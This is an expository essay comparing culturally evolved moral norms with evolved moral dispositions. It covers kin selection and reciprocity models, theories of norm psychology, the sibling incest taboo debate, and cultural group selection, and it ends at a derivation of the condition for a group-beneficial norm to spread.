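# Cultural evolution of moral norms compared with evolved moral psychology

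## What evolved dispositions and moral norms are, and how they can differ

Human morality draws on both genetic and cultural inheritance. The genetic inheritance includes tendencies that appear in people nearly everywhere, such as love for one's children, anger at cheats and loyalty to one's own side. The cultural inheritance consists of rules, ideals and punishments that each generation learns from others, and it varies a great deal between societies. The two often match, as when people who love their children also believe that parents ought to care for them. They can also differ, as when a community forbids something that no outsider would mind, or expects sacrifices that few of its members would make unprompted.

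### The basic terms

An *evolved disposition* is a tendency to feel, judge or act that develops reliably in humans because natural selection favoured it. An evolved tendency is not necessarily good, and people may no longer benefit from it.

A *norm* is a group's rule about what its members may, must or must not do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* points out that such rules cover the distance people keep in conversation as well as theft and broken promises. *Moral norms* are a narrower class of shared rules about how people ought to act. Breaking them draws disapproval or punishment, and people treat them as more than conventions. This last condition is the hardest to define. One test is to ask whether an authority could lift the rule. O'Connor (2019), in *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology*, mentions a study in which Amish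 schoolchildren agreed that working on Sunday would be all right if God said so, but mostly did not agree that stealing would be. *Questioning origins* (2025) documents disagreement among writers on the evolution of morality about where to draw the line between moral norms and conventions, and about which abilities a creature needs to count as a moral agent.

A *moral system* is the set of norms, justifications and means of enforcement that a community shares. *Cultural evolution* is the process by which socially learned beliefs and practices become more or less common because of differences in how people copy, keep and impose them.

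An adult's moral psychology is the product of three processes, which O'Connor lists as biological evolution, cultural evolution and individual learning. They run at different speeds, and biological evolution is very slow. In *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002) date the shaping of human social instincts to the Pleistocene, the epoch of the ice ages, and judge that genetic change in those instincts over the last 10,000 years has been insignificant. Customs and institutions have changed enormously in that time, though for most of history too slowly for anyone to notice in a lifetime. Individual learning happens within a single life.

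Sociopaths seem to lack the normal capacity for guilt, which suggests that it has a biological component. What people feel guilty about follows the norms of their society, and moral education affects how strongly they feel it. These influences also affect one another. Where a community punishes rule-breakers, people whose guilt stops them from breaking rules may do better than people who feel none, so a cultural practice can change which genetic tendencies selection favours.

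### Dispositions that natural selection favoured

Biologists call an act altruistic when it lowers the actor's reproduction and raises someone else's. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is altruistic in this sense, regardless of what, if anything, it thinks or feels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* distinguishes this from psychological altruism, which means caring about others and helping them for their own sake. Most evolutionary accounts first explain how biological altruism could spread, then treat human concern for others as one of the mechanisms that produce it.

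The oldest of these accounts concerns kin. Relatives are likely to carry copies of the same genes, so a gene that leads its bearer to help a relative can spread through the relative's offspring. W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that selection favours such help when *rb > c*, where *b* is the number of offspring the relative gains, *c* is the number the helper forgoes, and *r* is their degree of relatedness, the probability that both inherited the same gene from a common ancestor. For full siblings, *r* is one half. Cosmides, Guzmán and Tooby (2019), in *The Evolution of Moral Cognition*, give the example of a resource that would bring its owner one more offspring but would bring a sibling three. Helping then yields 1.5 copies of the gene for every copy that keeping the resource would yield, so the disposition to help spreads. If the sibling would gain only 1.5 offspring, helping yields 0.75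 copies, and the disposition becomes less common.

The same arithmetic predicts that relatives will disagree about how much to help each other. Suppose your sister stands to gain 5 units from your help. Your own disposition should move you to give up as much as 2.5 units to help her. Your mother, who is equally related to both of you, should urge you to give up as much as 5, and your sister should think it reasonable for you to give up as much as 10. Even in the family, where evolved feelings are strongest, they therefore don't lead to a single view of what siblings owe each other. Van Schaik, Brügger and Burkart (2026) propose in *Social interdependencies* that morality also began in the family, with the first "ought-thoughts" arising in animals caring for their young and only later extending to other social bonds.

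A mother cares for her children because she loves them. Humans are capable of such love because ancestral mothers who had it left more surviving children than those who did not. Cosmides and colleagues say that claiming a mother loves her children because she wants to spread her genes confuses these two levels of causation. Similarly, people like ice cream because fat and sugar were scarce and valuable to foragers, including people whom this taste is now making ill.

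Among siblings, how long two children live together while growing up predicts how much the younger will later sacrifice for the older. This also holds for stepsiblings and for unrelated children who grew up together on an Israeli kibbutz, all of whom know they are not kin. These feelings follow the cue of living together rather than beliefs about relatedness, so they are not a desire to benefit one's genes.

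The usual model of help between unrelated people, which kinship does not explain, is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each of two players decides whether to give up an amount *c* so that the other gains a larger amount *b*. Suppose first that players are paired at random each round and that a fraction *p* of them always help. Over *n* rounds, a player who always helps earns *n(pb − c)*, while a player who never helps earns *npb*, which is more whatever the value of *p*, so unconditional helpers die out.

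*Reciprocity* changes the outcome when the same two players keep meeting. A player using tit-for-tat helps in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. If *b* is 3, *c* is 1 and the relationship lasts five rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn 10 each. A tit-for-tat player who meets a cheat loses 1 in the first round and nothing afterwards, while the cheat gains 3 in total. With these values, tit-for-tat earns more on average than cheating when more than one player in eight uses it.

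Models of *partner choice* start from the fact that people can also leave a bad partner for a better one. Cosmides and colleagues describe experiments with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to split a sum of money and a responder either accepts or leaves both with nothing. When proposers outnumbered responders and had to compete for them, the average accepted offer rose to about 90 per cent of the sum. When responders outnumbered proposers, offers fell to about 25 per cent. When players could switch roles between rounds, so that neither side had better alternatives, offers settled near half. Partner-choice models suggest that a sense of fairness could have evolved among people who were free to leave a bad partner. The experiments show that bargaining power affects the offers people make today, but the claim that it also shaped the sense of fairness over evolutionary time is an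 inference.

The last standard account concerns *coalition psychology*, the set of dispositions for acting with one's own side against another. *The Evolutionary Psychology of War* divides the task into deciding whether to join a dangerous group effort and getting others to join. Readiness to fight should then depend on factors such as the relative strength of the two sides and the chance of success. People also treat members of their own group better than outsiders, even in experiments where the groups are arbitrary. Moral feeling often follows the same boundary. In many societies, a man earns praise for killing a rival from outside but shame and anger for killing a member of his own band.

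These dispositions may not be enough to explain human society. People cooperate in far larger numbers than other primates do, and *Norm violations and punishments across human societies* (2023) argues that models of kin selection and reciprocity cannot fully account for cooperation on this scale. Richerson and colleagues propose that culture explains much of the rest.

### How norms spread

Culture is a second system of inheritance. People acquire behaviour from others by imitation and instruction, and they are selective about whom they imitate. Richerson and colleagues describe three rules of thumb: copy the successful, copy the prestigious, and copy the majority. Each saves learners from having to try everything out themselves, but learners can also pick up useless practices along with useful ones. A newcomer who imitates a great hunter, for example, may copy his prayers as well as his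 way of making arrows. Copying the majority also makes each group more uniform, which preserves the differences between groups even when people move from one to another.

A rule can change as people teach it. In *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols (2025) told participants about an island where purple berries are poisonous to an imaginary people, the Glerks. Each participant wrote down what a Glerk parent would tell a child. The next set of participants learned about the island only from those summaries, and so on for four generations. The reasons tended to drop out, and more and more summaries amounted to "don't eat the purple berries".

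Learners read a bare instruction as a prohibition. The researchers ran the same experiment with four other dangers, such as climbing trees with weak branches, and the pattern was similar in each. Across all five, average agreement that the dangerous act was forbidden rose from 3.48 on a six-point scale among people who had read only the original text to 4.32 in the fourth generation. Agreement that Glerks are punished for it rose from 3.21 to 3.82. These shifts are modest, and the participants had nothing at stake in the invented world, but the advice had begun to turn into a rule without anyone in the chain setting out to make one.

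Enforcement keeps a norm in place once people have it. In experiments where players can contribute to a common fund, contributions fall towards zero because one person's failure to pay leads others to stop paying, but they hold steady when players can punish those who do not pay. Communities mostly use means that demand less of the punisher, such as gossip, criticism and refusing to cooperate. Punishment can make many different rules worth obeying, so neighbouring groups may settle on different ones and keep them for a long time. Many people also comply because they have *internalised* a norm, which means that they have come to want to follow it for its own sake, even when nobody is watching.

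### Three ways a norm can differ from a disposition

A norm can differ from evolved dispositions in *content*, by forbidding something that people have no evolved inclination to condemn. *Culture and moral development* (Shweder, Mahapatra and Miller, 1990) compared the moral ideas of children and adults in the Hindu temple town of Bhubaneswar, India, with those of families in a university neighbourhood of Chicago. People in Bhubaneswar considered it morally wrong for a widow to eat fish, though it injured nobody. According to a textbook from Maricopa Community Colleges, the act violated purity and respect for her dead husband. No one has proposed an evolved aversion to this specific act, but more general dispositions, such as disgust or loyalty, may still give the rule some of its force. How far such dispositions limit what a community can moralise is disputed.

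Moral norms and evolved dispositions can differ in *scope*, meaning whom they cover. Many people now believe that they ought to relieve suffering among strangers far away, and send money to UNICEF for children who will never be able to repay them. Neither kinship nor reciprocity directly explains this. But the gap between norm and disposition may be narrower than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that where people had little friendly contact with outsiders, a fairly undiscriminating concern for others would mostly have benefited relatives and likely partners in cooperation.

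Cheating a stranger by mistake can also be worse than helping one by mistake. With the payoffs used above for tit-for-tat, an agent loses 1 by helping someone who cheats and never returns, but misses out on 10 by cheating someone who would have become a partner. Cosmides and colleagues report simulations with those payoffs in which half of all encounters were one-off. Agents evolved to help about 70 per cent of the time even when they judged that they would probably not meet the other agent again. Some kindness to strangers may thus be an evolved disposition, though a duty to strangers on another continent extends it much further.

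Norms differ from evolved dispositions in *strength* when they require more than people are inclined to give. The Turkana, nomadic herders in East Africa with no central government, raid in parties of several hundred men who are neither kin nor everyday companions. The raiders run a substantial risk of death. Mathew and Boyd (2011), in *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare*, studied 88 recent raids and found that some warriors hung back or deserted, and that punishment helps keep the rest fighting. Loyalty to one's own side may well be an evolved disposition, but here it evidently falls short of what the community expects. The Turkana norm also differs in scope, because it requires men to fight beside others they hardly know.

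### Four processes behind the differences

Four processes can make moral norms differ from evolved dispositions. In *group cohesion*, a norm spreads or lasts because it helps a group stay united or compete with other groups. In *preference shaping*, people use upbringing, praise or example to influence what others want, and not only what they stand to gain or lose. In *self-presentation*, people adjust their speech or conduct, knowingly or not, to how others will judge their character, which can lead a community to profess a higher standard than the one its members feel. In *causal misattribution*, people attribute an outcome, or their own judgement, to something that did not cause it, and a norm can develop from the mistake.

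This is a way of sorting explanations, and a single norm may need several of them at once. For example, a group might require its warriors to fast before a raid. Fasting together might bond the men, their fathers might have raised them to be proud of it, each man might exaggerate how easy he finds it, and they might all believe that it deflects spears.

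## How far evolved psychology fixes the content of moral norms

People everywhere have moral norms, so something in human nature must make norms possible. How far human nature determines the content of those norms is much less clear. Children might be born inclined towards particular rules, such as a rule against sex with siblings, and need only a little prompting from adults to learn them. Or they might be born with little more than a good memory, a desire for approval and a readiness to learn from others, and get the rules from their community. Most researchers hold a view between these two.

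### Four positions

The boldest position is that natural selection supplied some of the content of moral norms. *Is Morality a Gadget?* (Heyes, 2019) traces the modern popularity of this view to the psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby, who argued in the 1990s that the mind contains many special-purpose mechanisms, each evolved for one task. Their leading example was a mechanism for detecting cheats. The evidence comes from reasoning puzzles, and *The evolution of moral belief* (Dale, 2022) describes some of them. People find it fairly easy to work out who is breaking a rule that nobody under twenty-one may drink beer in a bar. They also cope with an unfamiliar rule, that anyone who eats mongogo nut must have a tattoo on the chest. They do much worse at checking an "if... then" claim about pictures, such as that a red bird in the top drawing means an orange in the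 one below. If people were applying general logic, the subject should make no difference to how well they do.

The puzzles suggest that people have a talent for spotting broken rules, though psychologists dispute even that. They give less support to the idea that the content of moral rules is innate, because people also did well with an unfamiliar rule. Some nativists, who believe that moral psychology is innate, nevertheless argue for innate content. The psychologist Marc Hauser proposed that people inherit a propensity to develop specific moral rules, including a ban on sex between siblings.

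The theory of *morality as cooperation* leaves open where the content of moral norms comes from. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) starts from problems that recur wherever people live together, such as deciding who gets what without a fight. Game theory identifies solutions, and the theory predicts that people everywhere will regard seven of them as morally good: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting prior possession. These solutions may be instincts, inventions or institutions. *Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) states that the theory is compatible with any of these, but also lists among its predictions that genetically distinct mechanisms produce the seven types. One can reject that prediction and still accept that morality serves cooperation.

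A more cautious view is that people inherit a capacity for norms but learn their content. The philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed a model of this kind in 2006, which Heyes (2024) sets out and criticises in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*. In the model, people use one mechanism to identify behaviour that others treat as required or forbidden and to infer the rule. A second mechanism stores the rule and motivates them to follow it and to punish anyone who doesn't. Neither mechanism starts with any rules, so the same child could learn to accept cousin marriage or to be horrified by it.

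Maciej Chudek and Joseph Henrich work in the same tradition, which holds that culture helped create the capacity for norms because selection favoured people who handled their group's norms well. Supporters point out that norms exist in every society, that three-year-olds protest when a puppet does something the wrong way, and that adults tip in restaurants they will never visit again.

Dale defends the *innate biases model*, which Sripada also developed. It holds that people have, in addition to the norm capacity, a set of likes and aversions, mostly emotional, that make some norms easier to adopt than others. Such an aversion is not a belief that something is wrong. One of Dale's examples is a survey of 78 cultures, which found that food taboos apply to meat far more often than to any other food, though the forbidden animal varies. Meat is unusually likely to carry infection, so a readiness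 to feel disgust at it would have been useful, and each culture could then have based its own taboo on that disgust.

The model predicts that norms will cover much the same topics everywhere but differ in their details. Dale would abandon the model if one culture moralised food and sex while another moralised the colour teal and the amount of hair in the left eyebrow. This test is rather easy to pass, since any community has to regulate eating and sex somehow and has no need to regulate eyebrow hair.

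The scholars who give evolved psychology the smallest role attribute moral norms almost entirely to general learning and culture. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, cites the philosopher Jesse Prinz's view that no biological predisposition amounts to a moral rule "without cultural elaboration". Heyes argues that even the capacity for norms is largely cultural. In her account, small children learn to give things away because they get hugs for it, by the same process that teaches them to reach for toys. Later, they learn from the way adults talk to think in terms of what is required and forbidden. She calls this way of thinking a "gadget", meaning that people pass it on, as they pass on literacy, and no gene specifies it.

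Heyes's best evidence is that people confuse what is common with what is right. Researchers told children aged 4 to 13 that members of a group usually listen to a certain kind of music. The children then disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and some explained that it was "not allowed". An evolved device for detecting moral rules ought not to make this mistake so regularly. A nativist could answer that it was safer for our ancestors to see too many rules than too few. Heyes replies that this explains nothing unless someone specifies when the error would have helped our ancestors and shows that people still make it in those conditions.

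Heyes disagrees with Sripada and Stich about where the capacity for norms comes from, but all three leave the content of norms open to learning. Hauser and Dale think selection also influenced the content, by supplying rules (Hauser) or feelings (Dale). Evidence about which norms people have therefore mainly tests Hauser's and Dale's views, and can do little to settle the dispute about the capacity.

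### The argument from natural origins

One general argument holds that culture, including moral norms, should mostly lead people to do what serves their fitness, because the capacity for culture evolved by natural selection. If what people learned from each other tended to reduce their survival and reproduction, selection would have altered or removed that capacity. If this argument is sound, there is no need to examine particular norms. Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, calls it "the argument from natural origins", a name he takes from Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, and answers it with a model.

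Rogers imagined a species, the snerdwump, that lives in a changing environment and has two possible behaviours. The behaviour that suits the current environment adds *b* to an animal's baseline fitness *w*, and the other subtracts *b*. Some snerdwumps investigate and always find the right behaviour, but investigating uses up a share *c* of the benefit, which leaves them with *w + b(1 − c)*. Others copy a member of the previous generation, which may reduce their fitness slightly or not at all. In each generation the environment has a probability *u* of being disturbed, after which the two behaviours are equally likely to be the right one.

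For the graph in his paper, Rogers set *b* at 1, *c* at 0.9 and *u* at 0.8, and made copying free. An investigator then ends up 0.1 above the baseline. The first copier, surrounded by investigators, picks up behaviour that was right one generation ago. There is a 0.2 chance that the environment hasn't changed since, and if it has, the behaviour is worth nothing on average. The copier is therefore 0.2 above the baseline, and copying spreads. As it spreads, copiers increasingly copy other copiers, so their information gets older and their advantage shrinks. Copying stops spreading when five in every nine snerdwumps are copying, because copiers are then also only 0.1 above the baseline.

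The species now has culture, but its average fitness has not changed. The copiers do the right thing 55 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Selection keeps them because they avoid the effort of finding out for themselves what the right thing is.

Rogers measures how well behaviour fits the environment by the correlation *r = (1 − c)/((1 − u)(1 − s))*, where *s* is the cost of copying as a share of the benefit. With these values, *r* is 0.5. A theory that ignored culture would predict a correlation of 1 but explain only a quarter of the variation in behaviour.

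This refutes the argument as a general principle, but it does not show that culture can drift anywhere. In the model, *r* is always above zero and comes close to 1 when investigating is nearly as efficient as copying. Rogers concludes that biology may constrain some behaviours tightly and others hardly at all. The Aché, foragers in Paraguay, choose their prey much as a model without culture predicts, perhaps because the food supply changes too fast for tradition to be useful. Hunting techniques are hard to discover alone and slow to go out of date, so he expects models without culture to predict them badly.

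The model assumes that the benefit of a behaviour does not depend on how many others adopt it, and Rogers warns that this makes it a poor guide to social behaviour. This limits its application to moral norms, because the benefit of following a norm depends a great deal on whether neighbours follow it and punish those who don't. The model also leaves out any tendency to copy successful people, which could bring tradition closer to what serves fitness. So neither the argument from natural origins nor the reply to it establishes how much freedom moral norms have.

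### What universal norms can show

The largest body of evidence on the content of moral norms comes from ethnographies, the accounts anthropologists write after living with a community. Curry and his co-authors took a standard sample of 60 societies in six regions from an archive called the Human Relations Area Files. They collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from 603 sources, and coders judged whether each paragraph presented any of the seven cooperative behaviours as morally good or bad.

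The paragraphs contained 962 such judgements, of which 961 were positive. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who could admire open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid. The share of societies in which each value appeared ranged from 90 per cent for respect for property to 15 per cent, or nine societies, for dividing disputed resources fairly. Helping kin appeared in 78 per cent, helping the group in 73, reciprocity in 72, deference in 58 and bravery in 53. Gaps in the record may explain some of this variation, because the researchers found more of the seven values in societies with more paragraphs in the archive.

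Alfano and colleagues later extended the work to 256 societies. They listed words associated with keeping or breaking each of the seven kinds of rule and used software to count how often those words occurred. They again found most of the values in most societies and in every region, with minor differences by region and by how people got their food. The larger sample makes it less likely that the original 60 societies were unrepresentative. But the new texts come from the same archive, and the word counts depend on the anthropologists' vocabulary as well as the morality of the people they describe.

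Together the two studies make it hard to argue that societies disagree about everything. They are weaker evidence that approval is quite as uniform as 961 out of 962 suggests, because the coders' instructions allowed the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" to count as approval. They are also weaker evidence that the seven values are the whole of morality. The psychologist Paul Bloom, in a comment published alongside the original study, objected that people also moralise much that has little to do with cooperation, such as sex and the treatment of the dead. The study did not set out to count such norms.

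Societies that share values can still disagree about what to do. Curry and colleagues could record only whether a value was present, but they had the impression that societies differed in whether they put family or group first, and that some felt an overwhelming duty to take revenge while others gave priority to keeping the peace. Most and perhaps all societies forbid some harm, but Dale lists societies that permit harm to outsiders, women or disabled people.

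Even a universal norm need not be innate. All known cultures use fire, but that doesn't show that humans have an instinct for using it. People with similar brains who face similar problems may independently arrive at similar norms. For example, any community whose members freely steal from each other will soon have a reason to object to theft. Norms can also spread between neighbouring cultures or descend from a common ancestral one. Curry and colleagues chose their sample to reduce the effect of these links between cultures, though they grant that it does not remove it.

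Heyes points out that separate reinvention would be hard to believe only if societies agreed in detail, for instance if all of them forbade cousin marriage and had identical standards of fairness. In the ethnographies, societies agree only broadly, and either Dale's biases or reinvention would produce that.

### Infants who prefer helpers

Studying infants seems to avoid this difficulty, because they have had little time to learn. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants aged 6 to 10 months a red circle with googly eyes that tried to climb a slope. Twice it got halfway and slid back. On its third attempt, either a yellow triangle joined it and the two went up, or a blue square joined it and the two went down. When the researchers offered both shapes, the infants were more likely to reach for the helpful triangle. Bloom and Hamlin later took such results to show that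 babies judge characters by how good or bad they are.

Five years later, other researchers pointed out a flaw. The helping scene showed the climber bouncing at the top of the hill, while the hindering scene included a collision. Infants who liked the bounce and disliked the collision could have preferred the triangle without any thought of helping. The finding has also been hard to repeat. Heyes (2019) reports that only 37 per cent of experiments by other researchers found the preference.

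Even a reliable preference for helpers would fall well short of a moral norm. An infant who likes the helpful triangle need not think that the square that hindered did anything forbidden. Six months is also long enough to learn a good deal, including that people who help are pleasant to have around. Early appearance is evidence that a preference is innate only if infants could not yet have learned it, and establishing that requires studying what they see and hear at home.

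### The sibling incest taboo

The ban on sex between brothers and sisters is the strongest candidate for a norm that comes straight from an evolved disposition. Children of close relatives are more likely to have serious genetic disorders, so natural selection should favor avoiding inbreeding. In 1891 the Finnish scholar Edward Westermarck proposed that people who live closely together as young children later feel no sexual interest in each other, or feel an active aversion. Since children who grow up together are usually siblings, this would usually prevent inbreeding. Westermarck thought the aversion also gave rise to the taboo.

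The best-known evidence comes from the Israeli kibbutzim, where communal nurseries raised unrelated children in groups of about 15. The children ate, slept and showered together and spent at most three hours a day with their families. Researchers reported that members of a group very rarely married each other. According to *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?*, the anthropologist Joseph Shepher's data included 14 such marriages, and in eight of them the couple had joined the same group only after age six.

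Arthur Wolf found something similar in Taiwan, where some families adopted an infant girl and raised her alongside their son to be his wife. These couples had fewer children and divorced more often than other couples, unless the husband was at least nine years older.

Not everyone accepts the kibbutz evidence. When Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai interviewed people who had grown up in these groups, a third remembered strong sexual attraction to at least one member and another fifth remembered moderate attraction. Almost nobody reported aversion. Many said their group had discouraged romances between members, which would also explain why so few of them married each other. This objection doesn't apply to the Taiwanese marriages, because the families pressed the couples to marry.

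Bernard Williams pointed out in 1983 that the aversion, even if real, has the wrong content to explain the taboo. He called this the *representation problem*. The aversion concerns people one grew up with, while the taboo concerns siblings. A brother and sister who grew up apart fall under the taboo but should feel no aversion, while two members of a kibbutz group should feel the aversion but do not fall under the taboo. If the aversion simply turned into a rule, the rule would forbid sex between people who grew up together.

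Neven Sesardic offered the reply that Cofnas considers most promising. He suggests that the taboo begins when people misidentify the cause of their aversion. They do not know what causes it, so they explain it with a familiar category, and "my sister" comes to mind more readily than "someone with whom I spent my first years". Cofnas objects that "sister" is familiar partly because societies already have rules about how to treat sisters, which are among the things that need explaining. But he concedes that childbirth is hard to miss, and that people might naturally have grouped together the children of one mother. That seems to be most of what Sesardic needs, so the representation problem looks serious but not fatal.

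The *moralization problem*, which Wolf raised, is harder. A man's aversion to sex with his sister gives him a reason to avoid it, but no reason to stop other men from having sex with theirs. Similarly, a father's love might make him want everyone to put his children first, which is different from thinking that all parents should put their own children first. Communities even make rules against what people strongly want. According to work that Cofnas cites, all nomadic foragers restrict favouritism towards relatives.

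Westermarck argued that people condemn other people's incest because the thought of it disgusts them. But disgust does not reliably lead to condemnation. Many people find eating pig brains disgusting but not immoral. In one experiment, psychologists used hypnosis to make people feel disgust at an ordinary word, then had them judge a harmless act whose description contained it. The word's presence raised their average rating of the act's wrongness from 2.7 to 14 on a 100-point scale, which is still close to "not at all wrong".

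Debra Lieberman and Thalma Lobel tested the link directly by surveying people who had grown up in kibbutz groups. In their first study, those who had lived longer with peers of the other sex were no more likely to condemn sex between two members of a group. In the second, participants ranked ten acts from most wrong (1) to least wrong (10), and longer co-residence was associated with a harsher ranking (a correlation of −0.34). Differences in personal aversion accounted for this association. Cofnas dismisses the effect as very small, which somewhat understates a correlation of that size, but he makes a stronger point about the average rankings. Participants ranked sex between classmates at 8.86, milder than speeding at 6.66, and sex between siblings at 3.76, although they had lived more closely with their classmates than with their siblings. Aversion may make a moral judgement harsher, but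 here it was nowhere near enough to create a taboo.

Another reply is that an inbred child burdens the whole family, so selection might have favoured people who object to incest between their relatives, even when they are not involved themselves. Antfolk, Lieberman and Santtila (2012) tested this idea with 663 participants in *Fitness Costs Predict Inbreeding Aversion Irrespective of Self-Involvement* and concluded that the fitness cost to a person predicts their aversion whether or not they are involved. This would explain why people object to incest in their own families, but not why they also object to it among strangers, whose children would not burden them.

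A later study, *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion*, found that how long participants had lived with a same-sex sibling affected their moral judgement of inbreeding, but found no such pattern for opposite-sex siblings. This is the reverse of what one would expect from Westermarck's hypothesis, although the sample was too small to settle much.

Cofnas prefers a simpler explanation, that people noticed the harm to children born of incest. In a small community, a child who could never hunt or fight was a burden on everyone, so everyone had a reason to object to other people's incest. Since the danger comes from the parents being related, the rule would naturally be about siblings. This explanation avoids both problems. The anthropologist William Durham looked for evidence in 60 cultures and found references to weak or defective offspring in 20 of them.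 Pope Gregory I gave the same reason in the sixth century for forbidding marriage between cousins.

But 20 is a minority, even if the records are incomplete, and people may come up with a reason for a rule long after adopting it. The danger is also easy to miss. Until the 1960s, most Western scientists who considered the question believed that inbreeding did no harm.

The taboo is not universal either. Commoners in Roman Egypt seem to have preferred marriage between brother and sister for at least two and a half centuries, and Zoroastrian authorities encouraged it for much longer. Many traditional societies had no norm on the subject. These cases are hard to reconcile with an innate rule, but they are compatible with an innate bias that a community may override. Dale can reasonably say that a bias need not have the same content as the norm it favours, but he still needs to explain why people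 who feel an aversion to something would want to forbid it to everyone else.

In Cofnas's view, evolved dispositions shape what people want, and people make and enforce rules that serve those wants, whether or not the rules resemble the dispositions. Parents who love their children, for example, may support a ban on favouring relatives if they fear that a more powerful family will take everything. On this view, a society's rules depend largely on who has the power to impose them, though rules that frustrate many people's evolved impulses are less likely to last.

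## Norms that hold groups together

A society's rules may depend on who has the power to impose them, but how well a society does relative to its neighbours can also affect which rules spread. If one community's norms help its members hold their land or feed each other through a drought, that community may grow while others shrink, and its norms will become more common. *Cultural group selection* is the spread of a practice because groups that have it outlast or outgrow groups that lack it, or because other groups copy it.

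Richerson, Baldini and colleagues (2016), in *Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation*, trace the idea to Charles Darwin. He wrote that a tribe whose members were always ready to help one another and sacrifice for the common good would defeat most other tribes. He also thought that human groups differed little in biology but a great deal in customs. If so, competition between groups would mainly select among customs.

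For this to happen, neighbouring groups must have different norms and keep them despite contact, and some of those norms must make a group more successful than its neighbours.

### Why neighbouring groups have different norms

Punishment can stabilise almost any norm, as Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson argued in 1992 in *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. Suppose the 50 people in a village all expect each other to dig irrigation ditches. Digging takes 5 units of effort from each villager. Anyone who shirks loses the equivalent of 1 unit for each neighbour who disapproves, perhaps because that neighbour stops lending him tools. A shirker saves 5 units and loses up to 49, so he is better off digging. The same would be true of a norm of shaving one's head every morning, if shaving took as much effort as digging and the neighbours disapproved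 as strongly of those who didn't do it.

Punishing people takes effort too, but where nearly everyone follows the norm, there is hardly anyone to punish. In a village where only one person follows it, that person would have 49 others to punish and could not make any of them lose enough to change their behavior. Both villages are therefore stable, and accidents of history may decide which norm a village has. This leaves open why anyone makes the effort to punish. One proposed answer is that punishers gain something for themselves.

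Punishment does not always support cooperation. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) compared 16 societies using a game in which players could contribute to a common fund and punish each other. In some societies, players punished those who gave a lot as well as those who gave little, and cooperation stayed low.

Groups can also hand down a habit of punishing. In *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Baum and Richerson (2025) had groups of ten undergraduates play a similar game for ten rounds, with each group representing one generation. In one experiment, each generation received written advice from the one before. In another, some players stayed on into the next group. Over the generations, the groups got better at coordinating punishment of players who held back.

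Differences between groups also have to survive the arrival of newcomers. People who marry into another group bring their genes and pass them on, so steady migration makes neighbouring groups genetically alike. Customs can stay distinct because newcomers can adopt the local ones, and they have a reason to do so if their neighbours punish those who don't. Children seem to adapt easily. According to *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* (2025), by middle childhood they can quickly work out how kindly people behave in an unfamiliar setting and then behave similarly, but only in that setting.

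In *genetic group selection*, a gene spreads because groups where it is common do better than others. Many biologists doubt that this was ever strong in humans, since migration would have removed most of the differences between groups that it depends on. That objection is much weaker for customs, which is the main reason for treating cultural group selection separately.

### How one group's norms replace another's

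The slowest way for a norm to spread is for groups without it to disappear. *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (Soltis, Boyd and Richerson, 1995) used records from New Guinea to estimate how often groups died out or were absorbed after losing a conflict. At those rates, a norm that helped groups survive would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most groups in a region.

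The estimated rate of spread is fast compared with genetic evolution and fits the gradual growth of human societies over the last 10,000 years, but it is too slow to explain norms that change within a few generations. Because the estimate concerns a hypothetical norm, it shows that the process could work, not that any particular New Guinea norm spread this way.

A group can disappear without its members dying. Pekka Hämäläinen's history *The Comanche Empire* (2008) describes how people the Comanche captured as slaves, or their children, became Comanche within one or two generations. People may also leave a failing group for a more successful one, or stay and copy their neighbours. Copying can work much faster than conquest. Kido and Takezawa (2025) tested copying in two experiments with a common fund, varying whether participants saw information about a more cooperative group. In *Empirical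 evidence for the spread of Cooperation through copying successful groups*, they present the results as evidence that cooperation can spread by imitation, without war.

Other experiments have made groups compete directly. Eckel, Fatas and colleagues (2016), in *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, removed the lowest-earning groups from the game and found that contributions to the common fund became very high. In *Between-group competition and human cooperation*, competition raised contributions even though the researchers formed new groups every round, which left the groups no time to develop their own norms. Competition can evidently increase cooperation simply by giving people a stake in their group's success, so greater cooperation under competition is not by itself evidence that norms are being selected.

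### How much groups have to differ

Selection between groups can only work on differences between groups. Researchers measure these with *F*ST, the share of a trait's total variation that lies between groups rather than within them. Suppose people in two groups of equal size either accept or reject a norm, and *p* is the overall proportion who accept it. *F*ST is then the squared difference between either group's proportion and *p*, divided by *p(1 − p)*. If 80 per cent of one village accept the norm and 20 per cent of the other do, *p* is 0.5 and *F*ST is 0.09/0.25, or 0.36. *F*ST is 0 if the proportion is the same in both villages, and 1 if everyone in one village accepts the norm and nobody in the other does.

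Now suppose that following a norm costs a person *c* but produces benefits for the whole group. Within any group, people who follow it do worse than people who don't, by *c*. A group in which everyone follows it does better than a group in which nobody does, by an amount *B* that already takes the cost into account. The Price equation, named after George Price, who published it in 1970, splits the change in how common a trait is into a part due to differences between groups and a part due to differences within them. Here the change is proportional to

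*B* × (variance between groups) − *c* × (variance within groups).

The norm spreads if this is above zero, which means that *B/c* must be greater than the variance within groups divided by the variance between them. Since *F*ST is the share of variance between groups, the condition is

*B/c* > (1 − *F*ST)/*F*ST.

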